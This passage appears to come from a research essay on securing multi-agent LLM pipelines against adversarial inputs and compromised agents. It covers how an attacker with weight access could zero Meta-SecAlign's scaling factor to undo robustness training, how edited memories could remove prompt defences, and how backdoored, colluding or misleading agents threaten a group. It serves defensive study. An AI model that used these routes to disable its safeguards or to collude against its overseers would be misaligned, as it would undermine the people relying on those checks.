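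These defences change agents' prompts and memories, not their weights. They are very easy to add, but an attacker who can edit an agent's memory can remove them just as easily. Peigné and colleagues used handwritten attacks, which they call a major limitation. Asking agents to check their own answers had weak and uneven effects in the M-Spoiler experiments, and giving agents false memories as a defence might work no better against inputs optimized to attack them.

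### When somebody alters the weights

Robustness training changes a model's weights, so an attacker who can also change them can undo it. Meta-SecAlign is a clear example because it stores the training as a small addition to the original weights, multiplied by a factor *α*. Chen and colleagues let users lower *α* to trade security for usefulness without further training. An attacker on the reader's server could set *α* to zero and get the undefended model back.

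Further training could also weaken a defence that isn't stored separately. If the model were backdoored, the firm would have no reason to expect it to keep its safe behaviour once the trigger appears. None of the training studies above tested altered weights. The firm would need a checksum to detect the change, and agents and limits outside the reader's server to contain its effects.

### Training against white-box access to one member

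None of these studies trained a group against an attacker with white-box access to one of its members. Chen and colleagues used gradients in their tests, but only on single models. *TAMAS*, a benchmark for groups of four agents by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), includes compromised and colluding agents. Its attacker knows only the agents' roles and tools, not their models' parameters, so a good score would not show that a group can resist an attacker with white-box access.

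M-Spoiler suggests how such training might work. Developers could use the reader's weights and a simulated dissenter to tune inputs that mislead the reader, let the reader argue its case, and reward the analyst and the checker for keeping the right verdict. They would also have to reward both agents for changing their minds when the reader is right, or the training would make them stubborn. Developers would need to search for new attacks every time the analyst's or checker's weights changed, so this would take far more computing power than training on a fixed set of attacks.

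Even then, no amount of training would let the analyst and the checker recognise a plausible but false amount in the reader's extract without seeing the invoice.
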